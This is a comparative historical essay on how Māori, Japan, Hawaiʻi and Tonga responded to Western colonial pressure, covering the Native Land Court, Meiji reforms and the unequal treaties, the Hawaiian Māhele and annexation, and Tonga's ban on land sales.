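Over the following decades, Māori lost more land through courts and purchases than through confiscation. By custom, a clan held its land collectively, and families had rights to use particular gardens or fishing places. The Native Land Court, which Parliament established under Acts of 1862 and 1865, converted these rights into property that individuals could sell. Te Ara's *Native Land Court, 1865* describes the main stages of this process.

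1. A claimant asked the court to investigate the title to a block of land. The court dealt only with surveyed land, and the owners had to pay for the survey.
2. A judge, with Māori assessors, heard the rival claims. Hearings were often long, and people had to pay for travel and lodging to defend their rights.
3. The court issued a certificate naming the owners. Te Ara's *Native Lands Act 1865* explains that the certificate could list no more than ten people. For blocks above 5,000 acres the court could name the tribe instead, but apparently it never did.
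4. The governor exchanged the certificate for a Crown grant, which made the people named on it freehold owners. Relatives who had shared the land under custom had no title.
5. The new owners could sell, lease or borrow against the land. They could deal with private buyers, because the Acts had also ended the Crown's exclusive right to buy.

An Act of 1873 required the court to list every owner. This dealt with the exclusion of relatives but made the group easier to break up, because each person now had a share to sell. A purchaser could buy shares one at a time and then ask the court to divide the block, without the clan's agreement.

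Māori did not have to bring land to the court, but almost all the land they still owned in 1865 went through it. A single claimant could start a case, and relatives who stayed away risked losing their rights. Each group was formally free to stay out, just as it had been free not to acquire muskets, but staying out was unsafe when others took part.

In 1860 Māori still held most of the North Island. Between November 1865 and June 1872 the court issued titles to 5,013,839 acres, an area equal to more than a sixth of that island. By the early twentieth century only about 2 million of New Zealand's 27 million hectares remained in Māori ownership, according to Te Ara. (Tonga, whose constitution banned land sales, took a very different course.)

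### What lasted, and the present dispute

After losing most of their land and resources, Māori kept a voice in national politics but rarely had the power to block decisions. In 1867 Parliament created four Māori seats and gave every adult Māori man a vote. Four seats were fewer than the Māori share of the population would have justified, and there are now seven. Early Māori members could argue against land laws but could not outvote the settler members. Around 1900 James Carroll, a minister of Māori descent, tried to slow the sale of Māori land, but sales continued.

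Shared roles and standards survived better. Tribes and clans went on meeting and choosing leaders, although by the 1970s few children were growing up speaking Māori. From 1982 Māori communities opened immersion preschools (kōhanga reo), and schools followed. *New Maori generation seeks to reshape New Zealand's political landscape*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026), describes politicians from that generation who move easily between Māori institutions and the state. Preliminary results from the November 2026 election showed that 36 members of the new parliament, around 27 per cent, were of Māori descent (Rātana, 2026, *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament*).

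The Waitangi Tribunal was set up in 1975, and since 1985 it has been able to investigate claims going back to 1840. The Crown negotiates settlements with the tribes concerned. Its 1995 settlement with Waikato-Tainui included an apology and redress worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what the tribe had lost. In December 2025 the Tribunal reported on twentieth-century Northland. It found that the Māori councils Parliament set up in 1900 had too little money and power to govern, and that unpaid local taxes had contributed to further loss of land. According to Te Ao Māori News' *Tribunal* (2025), it recommended returning all Crown-owned land in the district and negotiating new ways of sharing power, but these recommendations do not bind the government.

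The Treaty's legal force is similarly vulnerable, because it depends largely on ordinary laws that a parliamentary majority can change. After taking office in 2023, the National-led coalition abolished the Māori Health Authority, moved to amend references to the Treaty in 19 laws and made it harder for Māori to prove customary title to the foreshore (Rātana, 2026, *Where political parties stand on Te Tiriti o Waitangi*).

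One coalition partner, the Act Party, holds that the chiefs ceded full sovereignty in 1840. Its Treaty Principles Bill would have written the party's own definition of the Treaty's principles into law. An estimated 42,000 people marched on parliament against the bill in November 2024, and it failed in April 2025. The coalition says its reforms aim to ensure equal treatment, while critics see them as an attack on the country's founding agreement. Tahana (2026), in *A lot now weighs on a few shoulders*, calls relations between Māori and the Crown the worst in generations.

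The 2026 election left the coalition with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. At the end of November the coalition was still negotiating with the small Opportunity Party. In *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, Oliver (2026) thought a government was unlikely to form before the new year.

Some Māori organisations have set their own terms for a new technology without waiting for the state. Te Hiku Media, a tribal broadcaster in the far north, wanted speech-recognition software for the Māori language. In 2018 it asked speakers to record themselves reading sentences, and in ten days about 2,500 people contributed around 300 hours of speech. Te Hiku turned down an American company's offer to buy language data, built its own tools, and wrote a licence that lets others use the data only in ways that benefit Māori.

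Te Hiku's licence could not prevent OpenAI from training its speech model Whisper, released in 2022, partly on Māori audio from the internet. In the Stanford Humanities Center's *AI*, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga asks more broadly whether AI will help Indigenous peoples sustain their languages and knowledge or become another coloniser.

### The comparison with Australia

Britain colonised Australia from 1788 without a treaty and treated the land as ownerless. *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* suggests several reasons why Aboriginal people fared even worse than Māori. Aboriginal people lived in smaller groups, often without chiefs whom the British recognised as negotiators. They had fewer firearms and were less valuable to the British as trading partners. Colonisation also began about fifty years earlier than in New Zealand, before Britain had abolished slavery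 and before humanitarian campaigners had made the treatment of Aboriginal people a scandal.

British opinion cannot be the whole explanation, because British authorities recognised Māori ownership of land and denied Aboriginal ownership in the same decade. In 1835, the year northern Māori chiefs declared their independence, the settler John Batman made a treaty with Aboriginal elders for land around what is now Melbourne. Governor Richard Bourke declared it void on the grounds that the land belonged to the Crown. By then half a century of land grants in Australia depended on the doctrine that Aboriginal people did not own the land. Australia's High Court rejected that doctrine only in 1992.

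Comparing tribes within New Zealand is a better test of whether military strength helped Māori keep their land, because the same treaty and climate of British opinion applied to every tribe. Ngāi Tahu, who were few and spread across most of the South Island, lost almost all of it through Crown purchases by 1864, without a war. The more numerous and better-armed tribes of the North Island still held most of their land in 1860. Numbers and guns probably helped them keep it longer, although settlers also found the open grasslands of the South Island easier to occupy. But the Waikato tribes' ability to resist also helped make them a target.

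The contribution of Māori institutions is harder to isolate. Chiefs who could speak for their people made a treaty possible, but they also gave the Crown someone to buy land from. The clearest effect of these institutions came after 1975, when Māori made gains because surviving tribes could bring claims, run schools and negotiate settlements. Military strength cannot explain those gains, which came more than a century after the main wars. The tribes still needed a mostly Pākehā parliament to create the Tribunal and fund the settlements, and the disputes since 2023 suggest that such support can weaken within a single term of government.

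## Japan after 1853: reform under foreign pressure

When American warships reached Japan in 1853, Japanese officials already knew that Britain had defeated the Qing empire in the First Opium War of 1839–1842, taken Hong Kong and opened Chinese ports to its traders. Japanese historians argue that the war convinced many in the government that Japan needed a strategy for absorbing Western science (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2025, *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*). Officials did little about it for a decade, but unlike the Mexica, they had a neighbour's defeat to study.

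### Before the warships

From 1603 the Tokugawa shoguns governed from Edo, now Tokyo, while the emperor in Kyoto was a figurehead. *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence* (Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng, 2018) puts the shogun's own territory at only 15 per cent of the country. Some 260 lords held most of the rest as domains, each with its own army, officials, taxes and laws. Japan had no national treasury or army, which made it hard to defend. But a large domain could try something new without waiting for the shogun.

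Satsuma, in the far south-west, drew on a translated English book to build Japan's first mechanised cotton mill. Its lord, Shimazu Nariakira, owned the book, but neither he nor his technical adviser, Ishikawa Masatatsu, could read English, so he sent it to Nagasaki. Translators there spent a year putting it into Dutch, which Ishikawa knew, and it turned out to be about cotton spinning. The mill opened in 1867, eleven years after Ishikawa's appointment.

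"Dutch learning" gave Japan a few people who could read a European language, but very little knowledge of engineering. Nagasaki was the only major port open to foreign trade, and only Dutch and Chinese ships could use it. For most of the Tokugawa period, importing a book in any other foreign language carried the death penalty. Juhász and colleagues found only eight Western technical books translated into Japanese between 1500 and 1860.

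Japan had higher taxes and more schooling than Qing China. Sng and Moriguchi (2014) argue in *Asia's little divergence* that the ruler of a very large territory cannot watch his officials closely, so he has to keep taxes low to stop them from exploiting taxpayers. Japan's smaller domains taxed more heavily than the Qing did and provided more public services. In 1874, two years after elementary school became compulsory, about 40 per cent of boys and 15 per cent of girls attended, although most parents still refused to send their children to government schools. Attendance on that scale must have rested partly on habits of schooling that were older than the law.

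### The unequal treaties

The shogunate opened two ports to American ships in 1854 and agreed to general trade in 1858. The *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*, available in English in "The World and Japan" Database, sets out which powers Japan gave up to the United States and which it kept.

| Subject | What Japan gave up | What Japan kept |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | American consuls tried Americans accused of crimes against Japanese | Japanese courts tried Japanese accused of crimes against Americans |
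| Trade | The treaty fixed import and export duties | Bans on opium imports and on exporting rice or wheat as cargo |
| Land | Americans could lease ground and buy buildings in the open ports | Americans gained no right to buy land or build fortifications |
| Movement | Americans could live in the open ports | At most ports, they could go no more than about 24 miles inland |
| Arms and experts | Americans could sell arms to other foreigners in Japan | Among Japanese buyers, only the government could buy arms, and it could hire American experts |

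Neither side could ask for a revision until July 1872. The negotiators signed versions in Japanese, English and Dutch and agreed that the Dutch one would count as the original, which avoided the ambiguity of the Treaty of Waitangi.

Other powers obtained similar treaties. In June 1866 the *Tariff Convention between Japan, France, Great Britain, Netherlands and the United States* based most duties on 5 per cent of a product's value. The University of Pittsburgh's *Treaty Ports* gives the standard rate elsewhere as 20 per cent. The treaties contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which required Japan to extend a concession made to one country to the others, so it could not easily bargain with them one at a time.

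These terms were humiliating, and they deprived the government of revenue and of a means to protect new industries. But the government kept its other powers. It could still tax land, run schools and raise an army, and foreigners could not buy up the countryside as settlers in New Zealand did.

### From resistance to reform

The shogunate signed because it could not risk a war. Its critics rallied to the slogan "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians", and two powerful domains tried to act on it. Satsuma retainers killed a British merchant in 1862, and a British squadron bombarded the domain's capital, Kagoshima, the following year. Chōshū, at the western end of the main island, fired on foreign ships in the adjacent strait, and in 1864 British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed its batteries.

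Both domains lost quickly but kept their governments and land. Their leaders could therefore act on what they had learned, an opportunity Moctezuma's successors never had, and they began buying Western weapons in earnest.

In 1868 the domains of Satsuma, Chōshū, Tosa and Saga defeated the shogunate's forces and announced the return of power to the teenage emperor. This was the Meiji Restoration, named after his reign. The victors dropped their talk of expelling foreigners and continued the Westernisation that the shogunate had begun. The Charter Oath, which the emperor swore that spring, promised deliberative assemblies and called for knowledge from "throughout the world" to strengthen imperial rule.

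The new government still had no national tax or army of its own. In 1871 it replaced the domains with prefectures run by officials it appointed. The lords resisted little, partly because the government paid them generous incomes and took over their debts.

A few months later, about half the leadership left for America and Europe on an embassy led by the nobleman Iwakura Tomomi. They stayed away for nearly two years. Nippon.com's *The Iwakura Mission* puts the party that sailed at more than 100 leaders, officials and students. According to JACAR, a digital archive of Japanese government records, the envoys held eleven rounds of talks with the United States but failed to get the treaties revised. They had more success studying factories, schools and parliaments. The three-year-old government seems to have felt fairly secure, since it could spare so many of its senior members.

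In 1873, without waiting for the others to return, the ministers who had stayed behind introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly on fighting, and a land tax of 3 per cent of a plot's assessed value. The tax mattered as much as the army because the treaties had capped the customs duties the government could charge.

Some of the money paid for foreign experts. A purchasing agent for the shogunate had advised bringing home an instructor, "a live machine", with each machine bought. Over the period the government hired about 2,400 foreigners, who together provided 9,506 years of work. Hiring peaked by about 1875. The foreigners were expensive, costing around 2 per cent of government spending in 1876, and the government meant to replace them. At the Imperial College of Engineering a young Scot, Henry Dyer, designed a course that mixed lectures in English with long internships,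 and its Japanese graduates took over posts that foreigners had held.

Recovering the lost powers took much longer. In 1886 the treaty powers met in Tokyo and approved a draft that would have created mixed courts of foreign and Japanese judges and required Japan to submit its new legal codes for the powers' approval. American Foreign Relations' *Extraterritoriality Japan* attributes the plan's failure to public anger in Japan. The government then negotiated with each country separately. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its consular courts, others followed, and in 1899 foreigners came under Japanese law. Japan regained control of its tariffs in 1911, after 53 years without it. Ayako Hotta-Lister's *The Revision of Japan's Early Commercial Treaties* (2018) describes how Japan achieved this using its new confidence after defeating Russia in 1905, though it still made concessions to Britain,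 by then its ally.

### Translating the industrial revolution

Japan could not protect its factories with high tariffs, so it had to help them in other ways. Juhász and colleagues think the most important was putting technical knowledge into Japanese.

Soon after Perry's arrival, the shogunate set up an Institute of Barbarian Books to compile English-Japanese dictionaries. Japanese had no words for many machines, and a technical literature would be useless if each translator invented different ones. The translators built new terms from Chinese characters that educated readers already knew. The writer Fukuzawa Yukichi made *denshin*, "telegraph", in 1866 from the characters for "electric" and "message". About 100 new words entered Japanese in a typical year before the 1860s. The figure rose to around 500 after the institute's first dictionary and passed 1,000 after a much larger one in 1871.

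The state also paid for most of the translation. Juhász and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the people they could identify as translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 had worked for the government. The national library's stock of technical books in Japanese grew from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890, when only English and French had more.

To test whether the books made a difference, the economists first measured how much each industry could gain from them. They compared 460 English-language technical manuals with summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852, using cosine similarity, which is 0 when two texts share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. Textile yarn scored 0.146, the highest of any industry, while charcoal scored below 0.01 because the industrial revolution had barely changed how people made it. The economists then compared these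 scores with export growth between 1880 and 1910 in 93 industries and 37 countries and colonies.

In Japan, an industry one standard deviation higher on this scale increased its exports 12 percentage points a year faster and its productivity 1.2 points a year faster. High-scoring industries also did better in regions where people spoke English, French, German or Italian than in other regions. Those four languages accounted for 84 per cent of the world's technical books in 1870. In poorer countries, high-scoring industries tended to fall behind.

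In the study, Japan's high-scoring industries grew more slowly than others between 1875 and 1880, as they did elsewhere in Asia. The pattern reversed around 1890, and by 1895 the advantage of high-scoring industries was statistically clear. Manufactured goods rose from about a quarter of exports in 1883 to around 60 per cent after 1896. Japan had opened to trade in 1858 and completed many of its main reforms by 1875, so the economists doubt that either can explain such a late and sudden change.

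Juhász and colleagues are probably right about free trade, but their case against the other reforms is weaker. Schools and engineering colleges founded in the early 1870s would not have supplied factories with many trained people until the middle or late 1880s, just when the books appeared, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of the books from that of the schooling. The score also explains only about a tenth of the variation in growth among Japanese industries. Juhász and colleagues themselves call translation necessary but not sufficient, and point out that China published technical books on a huge scale from the 1950s without sustained growth until after 1976.

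### Why Japan centralised and China did not

Qing China faced the same powers earlier than Japan did. In the 1860s its officials began what they called Self-Strengthening, opening arsenals, shipyards, naval academies and language schools, and later telegraph lines and cotton mills. But the reforms were mostly about weapons, and the court left landholding and village education much as they were. The authorities tore up China's first working railway, a 14.5-kilometre line, in 1877 amid local unrest.

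Individual policymakers across Asia wanted development, according to a review of Peer Vries's *Averting a Great Divergence*, a history of the Japanese state and economy. The review names Li Hongzhang, one of China's leading Self-Strengtheners, as an example. This counts against an older explanation that Japan's leaders wanted to modernise and China's did not. Popular hostility to reform cannot explain the difference between the two countries either, since Japanese villagers also rioted against it.

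Koyama and colleagues use a mathematical model to argue that the size of the two countries was decisive. The model treats a country as a line with possible invaders at one or both ends. A government chooses where on the line to put its base and how strong to make it. Doubling the base's strength takes four times the resources, and that strength declines with distance. If the government leaves too long a stretch undefended, the people there revolt and the government collapses.

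When a country is threatened from only one end, a single government does best because it can spend the whole country's taxes on that frontier. For centuries, China's main enemies were on the northern steppe, close to its capital, Beijing. When both ends are threatened, one government is still best if the country is short enough for a base in the middle to protect both. In a longer country, the middle is too far from either end, and two governments can each guard a frontier more cheaply.

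After 1842 China faced European navies on its coast and Russian pressure on its northern land frontier, and in 1874 its senior officials argued over whether to defend the coast or the frontier first. To defeat the Taiping Rebellion (1850–1864), a vast civil war in the south, the court had already let provinces raise armies and keep a new transit tax. But it never fully trusted them and kept the final say on new institutions. This left the central government weak and the provinces unable to act freely. By 1884, according to figures in Juhász and colleagues, Japan was collecting eight times as much tax per person as China.

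Koyama and colleagues illustrate the model with an imaginary China and Japan. China is 18 units long, one for each province of China proper, and Japan is 2 units long. A divided Japan goes bankrupt once the threat at each end passes 1.6 on their scale, while a united Japan stays solvent up to 6.8. China, already facing a threat of 20 from the north, can no longer fund a single government once a second threat passes 1.6.

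These thresholds are weak evidence, because the model's values were chosen to make the contrast easy to see. With those values, each half of a divided Japan collects just enough tax to cover the fixed cost of government and cannot pay for any defence. The general result, that small countries gain more from uniting against threats on two sides, does not depend on the numbers. But the model was built to explain China and Japan, so those two cases cannot also test it. The countries also differed in other ways. China had just fought the Taiping war and had a Manchu dynasty that many of its Han Chinese subjects distrusted, whereas the men on both sides of Japan's civil war were mostly samurai officials with similar educations.

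The comparison is still useful because it shifts the focus from attitudes to what each government could do. Chinese officials became much keener on reform after Japan defeated China in 1894–1895, and in the 1900s the court announced changes to government, schooling and the army modelled on Japan's. These reforms included provincial assemblies, which helped to bring down the dynasty in 1911–1912 by declaring independence from it.

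### Whose agency survived

Japan's state kept its independence, but most Japanese had no part in deciding how to use it. The samurai, about one person in twenty, had been the ruling class. The new government turned their stipends into bonds, banned them from wearing swords and gave their military role to conscripts. In 1877 tens of thousands of them rebelled in Satsuma under Saigō Takamori, who had commanded imperial forces against the shogunate nine years earlier. The conscript army defeated them within months.

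Farmers protested first and in larger numbers. They could not stop the reforms, but at great risk they got some of them softened. In 1873 and 1874 they revolted against the land tax, the schools and conscription, and some uprisings of that decade involved as many as 100,000 people. In a few places villagers believed that the government was draining people's blood and sending it along the new telegraph wires to foreigners who drank it. The authorities put the revolts down by force and often executed the leaders, but they later made concessions, cutting the land tax to 2.5 per cent in 1877 and compulsory schooling from eight years to three in 1880.

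The 1889 constitution gave some Japanese a formal say in government. In the National Diet Library's *The Constitution of the Empire of Japan*, every law and the annual budget need the consent of a parliament, the Diet. But if the Diet rejected a budget, the government could reuse the previous year's. The emperor commanded the armed forces, declared war and made treaties, and only he could propose changes to the constitution. About 1 per cent of the population could vote in the first election. Eight of the ten ministers who countersigned the constitution came from Satsuma or Chōshū.

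Meiji Japan therefore had collective agency only in part. Many people cared about national independence and could sometimes make the government change course, as they did in the 1880s by protesting against mixed courts. But the revolts of the 1870s show how much the government relied on force to carry out its other aims.

Other peoples lost their agency to the new Japanese state. In 1869 it renamed the large northern island Hokkaido and began to settle it with farmers. It soon classed much of the Ainu's hunting and fishing land as state property. An 1899 law offered Ainu families small plots if they would farm. The Ryukyu kingdom, in the islands south of Satsuma, had long paid tribute to China while Satsuma secretly controlled it. In 1879 Tokyo sent soldiers and police, removed the king and made the islands a prefecture, Okinawa.

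Japan learned from the Western powers both how to resist them and how to govern other people, and it subjected Korea to the treatment it had itself resented. After a Japanese warship provoked a clash, Japan obtained a treaty in 1876 that exempted its citizens in Korea from Korean courts. It made Korea a protectorate in 1905 and annexed it in 1910, a year before Japan regained control of its own tariffs.

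### Change in the name of the past

Few governments have changed daily life as much as the Meiji government did while claiming to restore an old order. The claim was believable because the emperor's dynasty was ancient. Emperors had also held so little power for so long that nobody could say exactly what restoring their rule required. The reformers could therefore abolish the shogunate as a usurpation, then the domains, then the samurai's legal privileges, and present each step as a return to direct imperial rule.

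They used the same language abroad. A letter introducing the Iwakura Mission to foreign heads of state, held in a collection at the University of Delaware, begins with the emperor's unbroken descent from a "Heavenly Ancestor". When the emperor gave Japan a constitution drafted largely on German lines, he swore to his ancestors to preserve "the ancient form of government".

The story gave people a reason to obey that did not depend on admiring foreigners. Conscripts and schoolteachers had new jobs, but they could understand them as loyal service, which Japanese people already respected. In this respect, Japan did well on the test of whether roles and standards still made sense, although the samurai who rebelled in 1877 thought the government had betrayed those standards.

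It also had a serious drawback. If the emperor alone commanded the army and navy, their officers could claim to answer to him and not to the cabinet. In the 1930s they used that claim to escape civilian control, and the wars that followed ended in 1945 with defeat and nearly seven years of foreign occupation.

### Did Japan have a choice?

The best evidence that Japan had no choice about whether to reform is how much the two sides in the civil war came to agree. Before it fell, the shogunate had set up a translation institute, started a modern navy and approved a railway. Its enemies fought it in the name of expelling foreigners, then continued much the same programme. Koyama and colleagues report that by the 1860s leaders in every camp accepted the need for radical reform and argued mainly about its speed and method. If the shogunate had won in 1868, Japan would probably still have built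 a central government and a Western-style army.

China had strong reasons to reform too, yet for thirty years it did so only in part. Foreign pressure made staying the same very dangerous, but a government could still respond badly or too late. Japan's response also depended on decisions that could have gone differently. The lords might have fought for their domains in 1871, the government might have kept the land tax at 3 per cent and faced more revolts, and the Diet might have controlled the army. Polanyi praised the English Crown for slowing a change it could not prevent. The Meiji leaders instead imposed change faster than many of their subjects wanted because they judged that foreign powers would not wait, though they slowed down where resistance was strongest.

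The claim that Japan had no choice is least convincing when applied to its empire. Japanese leaders argued that a weak Korea would fall to Russia and become a base for attacking Japan, and the fear was reasonable. But in 1873, when Japan was far weaker, ministers in Tokyo planned to send Saigō to Korea on a mission likely to start a war. Iwakura and his colleagues came home that autumn and stopped it, arguing that Japan needed to reform itself first.

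## Hawaiʻi and Tonga: similar constitutions, different land laws

Quickly adopting a stronger society's institutions may have helped Japan, but it did not keep Hawaiʻi independent. Hawaiʻi had a written constitution in 1840, 49 years before Japan, and Britain and France recognised its independence in 1843. Gonschor's *Survival and State Building in the Kingdom of Tonga* (2024) calls Hawaiʻi the only non-Western state of the nineteenth century to escape the kind of unequal treaties that Japan spent decades undoing. The United States still annexed it in 1898. Tonga, a smaller Polynesian kingdom about 5,000 kilometres to the south-west, copied most of its 1875 constitution from Hawaiʻi's but wrote its own land law, and it never became a colony.

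### The chiefs' reforms

Kamehameha I, who had united the Hawaiian islands partly with foreign guns, died in May 1819. That November his son Liholiho ate with women at a public feast, breaking a central rule of the kapu system, the sacred prohibitions that upheld the authority of chiefs and priests. He then ordered the temples destroyed. Two of Kamehameha's widows, Kaʻahumanu and Keōpūolani, had pressed for the change. A cousin of Liholiho who fought for the old religion died in battle.

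The first American missionaries arrived only the following spring, so they did not cause the decision to end the kapu. But for forty years Hawaiians had watched foreigners break the kapu without being punished, while new diseases killed people who kept it. *Preparing to Be Colonized* (Banner 2005) summarises the historian Lilikalā Kameʻeleihiwa's view that the chiefs took up Christianity, trade and written law to fill the void left by the kapu.

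Reading spread quickly once the chiefs supported it. By the early 1830s mission schools had about 50,000 pupils, most of them adults. The kingdom later ran its own national schools. According to Goodyear-Kaʻopua and Kuwada, its literacy rate was at least as high as those of the major powers.

The chiefs also kept using older institutions. Noelani Arista's *The Kingdom and the Republic* recounts that a council of chiefs met for several days in December 1827 to consider a British whaling captain's libel complaint against an American missionary, who had reported that the captain bought a Hawaiian woman. The constitution of 1840 added a house of nobles and an elected house, and for the first time distinguished the king's property from the government's.

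In February 1843 a British naval officer, Lord George Paulet, used a single frigate to force Kamehameha III to surrender the kingdom. His superior, Rear Admiral Richard Thomas, came to Honolulu and restored the king's sovereignty in July. Hawaiian envoys were already in Europe, and in November Britain and France jointly recognised the kingdom and promised never to take possession of it. The United States also recognised the kingdom but did not make the same promise.

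Historians disagree about whose institutions these were. *No Makou Ka Mana* (Beamer 2015) argues that the chiefs combined selected foreign tools of government with Hawaiian ones to resist colonialism, while remaining chiefs and Hawaiians. *A Genealogy of Punishment in Hawaiʻi* (Keahiolalo-Karasuda 2020) describes the 1840 constitution as the formal start of a process that ranked Western values above Hawaiian traditions. J. Kēhaulani Kauanui's book, reviewed in *Paradoxes of Hawaiian Sovereignty* (Sugimoto 2019), criticises modern nationalists who treat the kingdom as untouched by colonialism. These views are partly compatible, because chiefs could freely choose a law and still impose it on people who did not want it, most clearly in the case of the land reform.

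### The land division of 1848

Before the reform, nobody in Hawaiʻi could sell land. Commoners used plots in return for labour and produce, chiefs supervised them, and the king could reassign the chiefs' lands. Foreigners held land on the same revocable terms. Britain asked for full ownership rights in the 1830s and the United States in the 1840s, but the government refused both. The minutes of an 1846 royal council record that the king and chiefs "laughed very heartily" at foreigners who thought they did not know what their land was worth.

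Banner argues that fear of annexation changed the chiefs' minds. Britain had taken New Zealand in 1840 and France had taken Tahiti in 1842, and Paulet had shown how easily Hawaiʻi could be taken too. In December 1847 Kamehameha III asked his council whether a foreign power would respect his lands. William Lee, his American chief justice, answered that it would respect his private lands unless he resisted and was conquered. The king then asked for his lands to be registered in the same book as everyone else's, so that no conqueror could mistake them for government property. Banner calls the reform "a kind of vaccine" because the chiefs adopted one part of a coloniser's law so that they would keep their estates if Hawaiʻi was colonised. Elsewhere in the Pacific, colonial governments imposed such changes, as New Zealand's did through the Native Land Court.

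A commission in Hawaiʻi began recording land claims in 1846. Early in 1848 the king and the chiefs divided the land between them in more than 240 agreements. This division, or Māhele, gave the whole reform its name. The king then transferred most of his share to the government. In July 1850 the legislature allowed foreigners to buy land, and in August it gave commoners full title to the plots they lived on and farmed, provided they had filed a claim.

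| Owner | Land after the reform | Average grant, in one large sample |
|---|---|---|
| Chiefs | 1.6 million acres | 1,523 acres for high chiefs, 74 for lesser ones |
| Government | 1.5 million acres | – |
| King | Nearly 1 million acres | – |
| Commoners | 29,000 acres | 2.7 acres |

Commoners were the great majority of the population but received less than 1 per cent of the land. According to Images of Old Hawaiʻi (2024), a history site, 29,221 adult men could have claimed land, and the commission made 9,337 awards. Many commoners lived in remote places or could not read the notices, and others preferred the old arrangements. Some chiefs threatened tenants who tried to claim. The legislature refused to extend the commoners' deadline of February 1848 but repeatedly extended the chiefs' deadline, finally to 1895.

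In 1845 commoners from Maui warned in a petition that foreigners arrived with cash and Hawaiians had none, so that "we, to whom the land has belonged from the beginning, will dwindle away". In 1850 the nobles unanimously supported letting foreigners own land, though the elected house at first opposed it. This episode fits Beamer's account of chiefs acting for themselves better than his claim that they were protecting the whole nation.

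Scholars still disagree about how fast Hawaiians lost their land. The geographer Donovan Preza, whom Hiraishi interviewed for *What if the Great Māhele Wasn't a Foreign Imposition?*, found that Hawaiians bought more than 167,000 acres of government land in addition to the plots they claimed. He thinks they lost most of their land after the monarchy fell in 1893. But UBC Press, describing Robert Stauffer's study of one Oʻahu valley, says that 90 per cent of all land passed into the ownership or control of non-Hawaiians in the fifty years before then.

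The second figure must include leases, because the crown and government still owned about 1.8 million acres, over two-fifths of the islands, when the United States took over. The purchases Preza counted, added to the original awards, come to only about 5 per cent of the islands' land. Argueta Funes (2026) shows that the meaning of the reform was unsettled at the time too, since both Hawaiians and foreigners appealed to older land customs in resource disputes after 1848.

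### Sugar, Pearl Harbor and the overthrow

A trade treaty that took effect in 1876 let Hawaiian sugar into the United States free of duty. Sugar exports to the United States grew from 21 million pounds that year to 114 million in 1883 and 224.5 million in 1890, according to figures Somerville takes from the economists Sumner La Croix and Christopher Grandy. *The Political Instability of Reciprocal Trade* (La Croix and Grandy, 1997) argues that the treaty gradually weakened Hawaiʻi's bargaining position by working as intended. Planters invested in mills and irrigation that were profitable only with access to the American market, which the United States could threaten to close whenever the treaty came up for renewal. In return for renewing the treaty, the United States obtained exclusive use of Pearl Harbor in 1887.

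In the same year, the Hawaiian League, a largely American group backed by an armed militia, made King Kalākaua sign a new constitution. ckbk's *American Sugar Barons Take Over Hawaii* describes how the constitution moved most of his power to a League-dominated cabinet and gave the vote to foreigners, except Asians. Property requirements shut most Native Hawaiians out of elections for the upper house.

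The population had changed greatly by then. *King Kalakaua*, a biographical essay, gives an estimate of 400,000 Hawaiians when James Cook arrived in 1778 and a count of 40,622 Native and part-Hawaiians in 1890. The 1778 figure is very uncertain, but historians agree that the decline was catastrophic and disease caused most of it. Planters brought in workers from China, Japan and Portugal, so by 1890 Hawaiians were a minority of the islands' 90,000 people. Only about 2,000 of the non-Hawaiians were American.

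The US tariff of 1890 removed the duty on other countries' sugar and paid American growers a subsidy, which ended Hawaiʻi's advantage. Within two years the value of its sugar exports fell from $13 million to $8 million, according to a Macmillan textbook. Annexation would have made Hawaiian planters eligible for the subsidy, though some of them opposed it because American law banned the contract labour they relied on. Beamer instead stresses the motive of securing Pearl Harbor, where American rights could lapse after 1894 and the navy had done nothing to develop the harbour.

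In January 1893 Queen Liliʻuokalani tried to replace the 1887 constitution with one that restored royal power and limited the vote to Hawaiian subjects. A committee of lawyers and businessmen, most of them American by birth or descent, decided to remove her. The American minister, John L. Stevens, ordered marines and sailors ashore in Honolulu. Under protest, the queen gave up her authority to the United States rather than to the committee, expecting Washington to reverse what its minister had done, as Britain had reversed Paulet's seizure. President Grover Cleveland agreed that she had been wronged, but the new government refused to restore her and he did not use force.

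Hawaiians could still organise. When President William McKinley sent the Senate an annexation treaty in 1897, two associations of men and women held meetings on five islands and collected 21,269 signatures against it in three weeks. The US National Archives says this was more than half of the 39,000 Native and part-Hawaiians counted in that year's census, although some signatories were children. (Beamer's total of nearly 40,000 includes a second petition, which some of the same people may have signed.) Four delegates took the petition to Washington, where the treaty had only 46 of the 60 votes it needed, according to the University of Hawaii at Manoa Library.

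Then the United States went to war with Spain, and Hawaiʻi became a useful stop on the way to the Philippines. In July 1898 Congress annexed the islands by joint resolution, which required only a simple majority in each house. Lawyers and historians still argue over whether a domestic resolution could legally annex a foreign country.

### Tonga copies Hawaiʻi, except on land

Tonga had one government before Europeans arrived, but that order collapsed into civil war around 1800. Tāufaʻāhau, a chief from the northern islands, became a Methodist, took the name George Tupou after the British king, and used war and alliances to reunite the country by the middle of the century.

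Tupou I adopted foreign institutions slowly. In 1855 Charles St. Julian, a Sydney journalist who represented Hawaiʻi in the region, urged him to end the compulsory labour that commoners owed their chiefs, collect taxes in cash and divide the powers of government. The king did not yet feel secure enough to offend the chiefs, and he freed commoners from compulsory labour in 1862, once he had beaten his rivals.

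In 1871 British settlers petitioned to be exempt from Tongan courts on the grounds that the country was only "semi-civilized". Tupou I sent his adviser, the former missionary Shirley Baker, to Sydney, and Baker came back with a copy of Hawaiʻi's 1864 constitution. The bill of rights and structure of government in Tonga's 1875 constitution are essentially copies of the Hawaiian ones. Gonschor reports that Tupou I and Baker wrote the third part, on land, without a foreign model.

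Tonga's constitution forbade anyone to sell land, and PacLII's *The Constitution of Tonga* still lists the ban as clause 104. After revisions in the 1880s and 1890s, all land belonged to the crown, and nobles held hereditary estates. Commoners could receive hereditary plots from a noble or the government, and foreigners could only lease. Banner says the king and chiefs had prevented sales to foreigners throughout the century, so the constitution made their existing policy law. The Māori King movement had also tried to prevent land sales, but not every tribe was under its authority.

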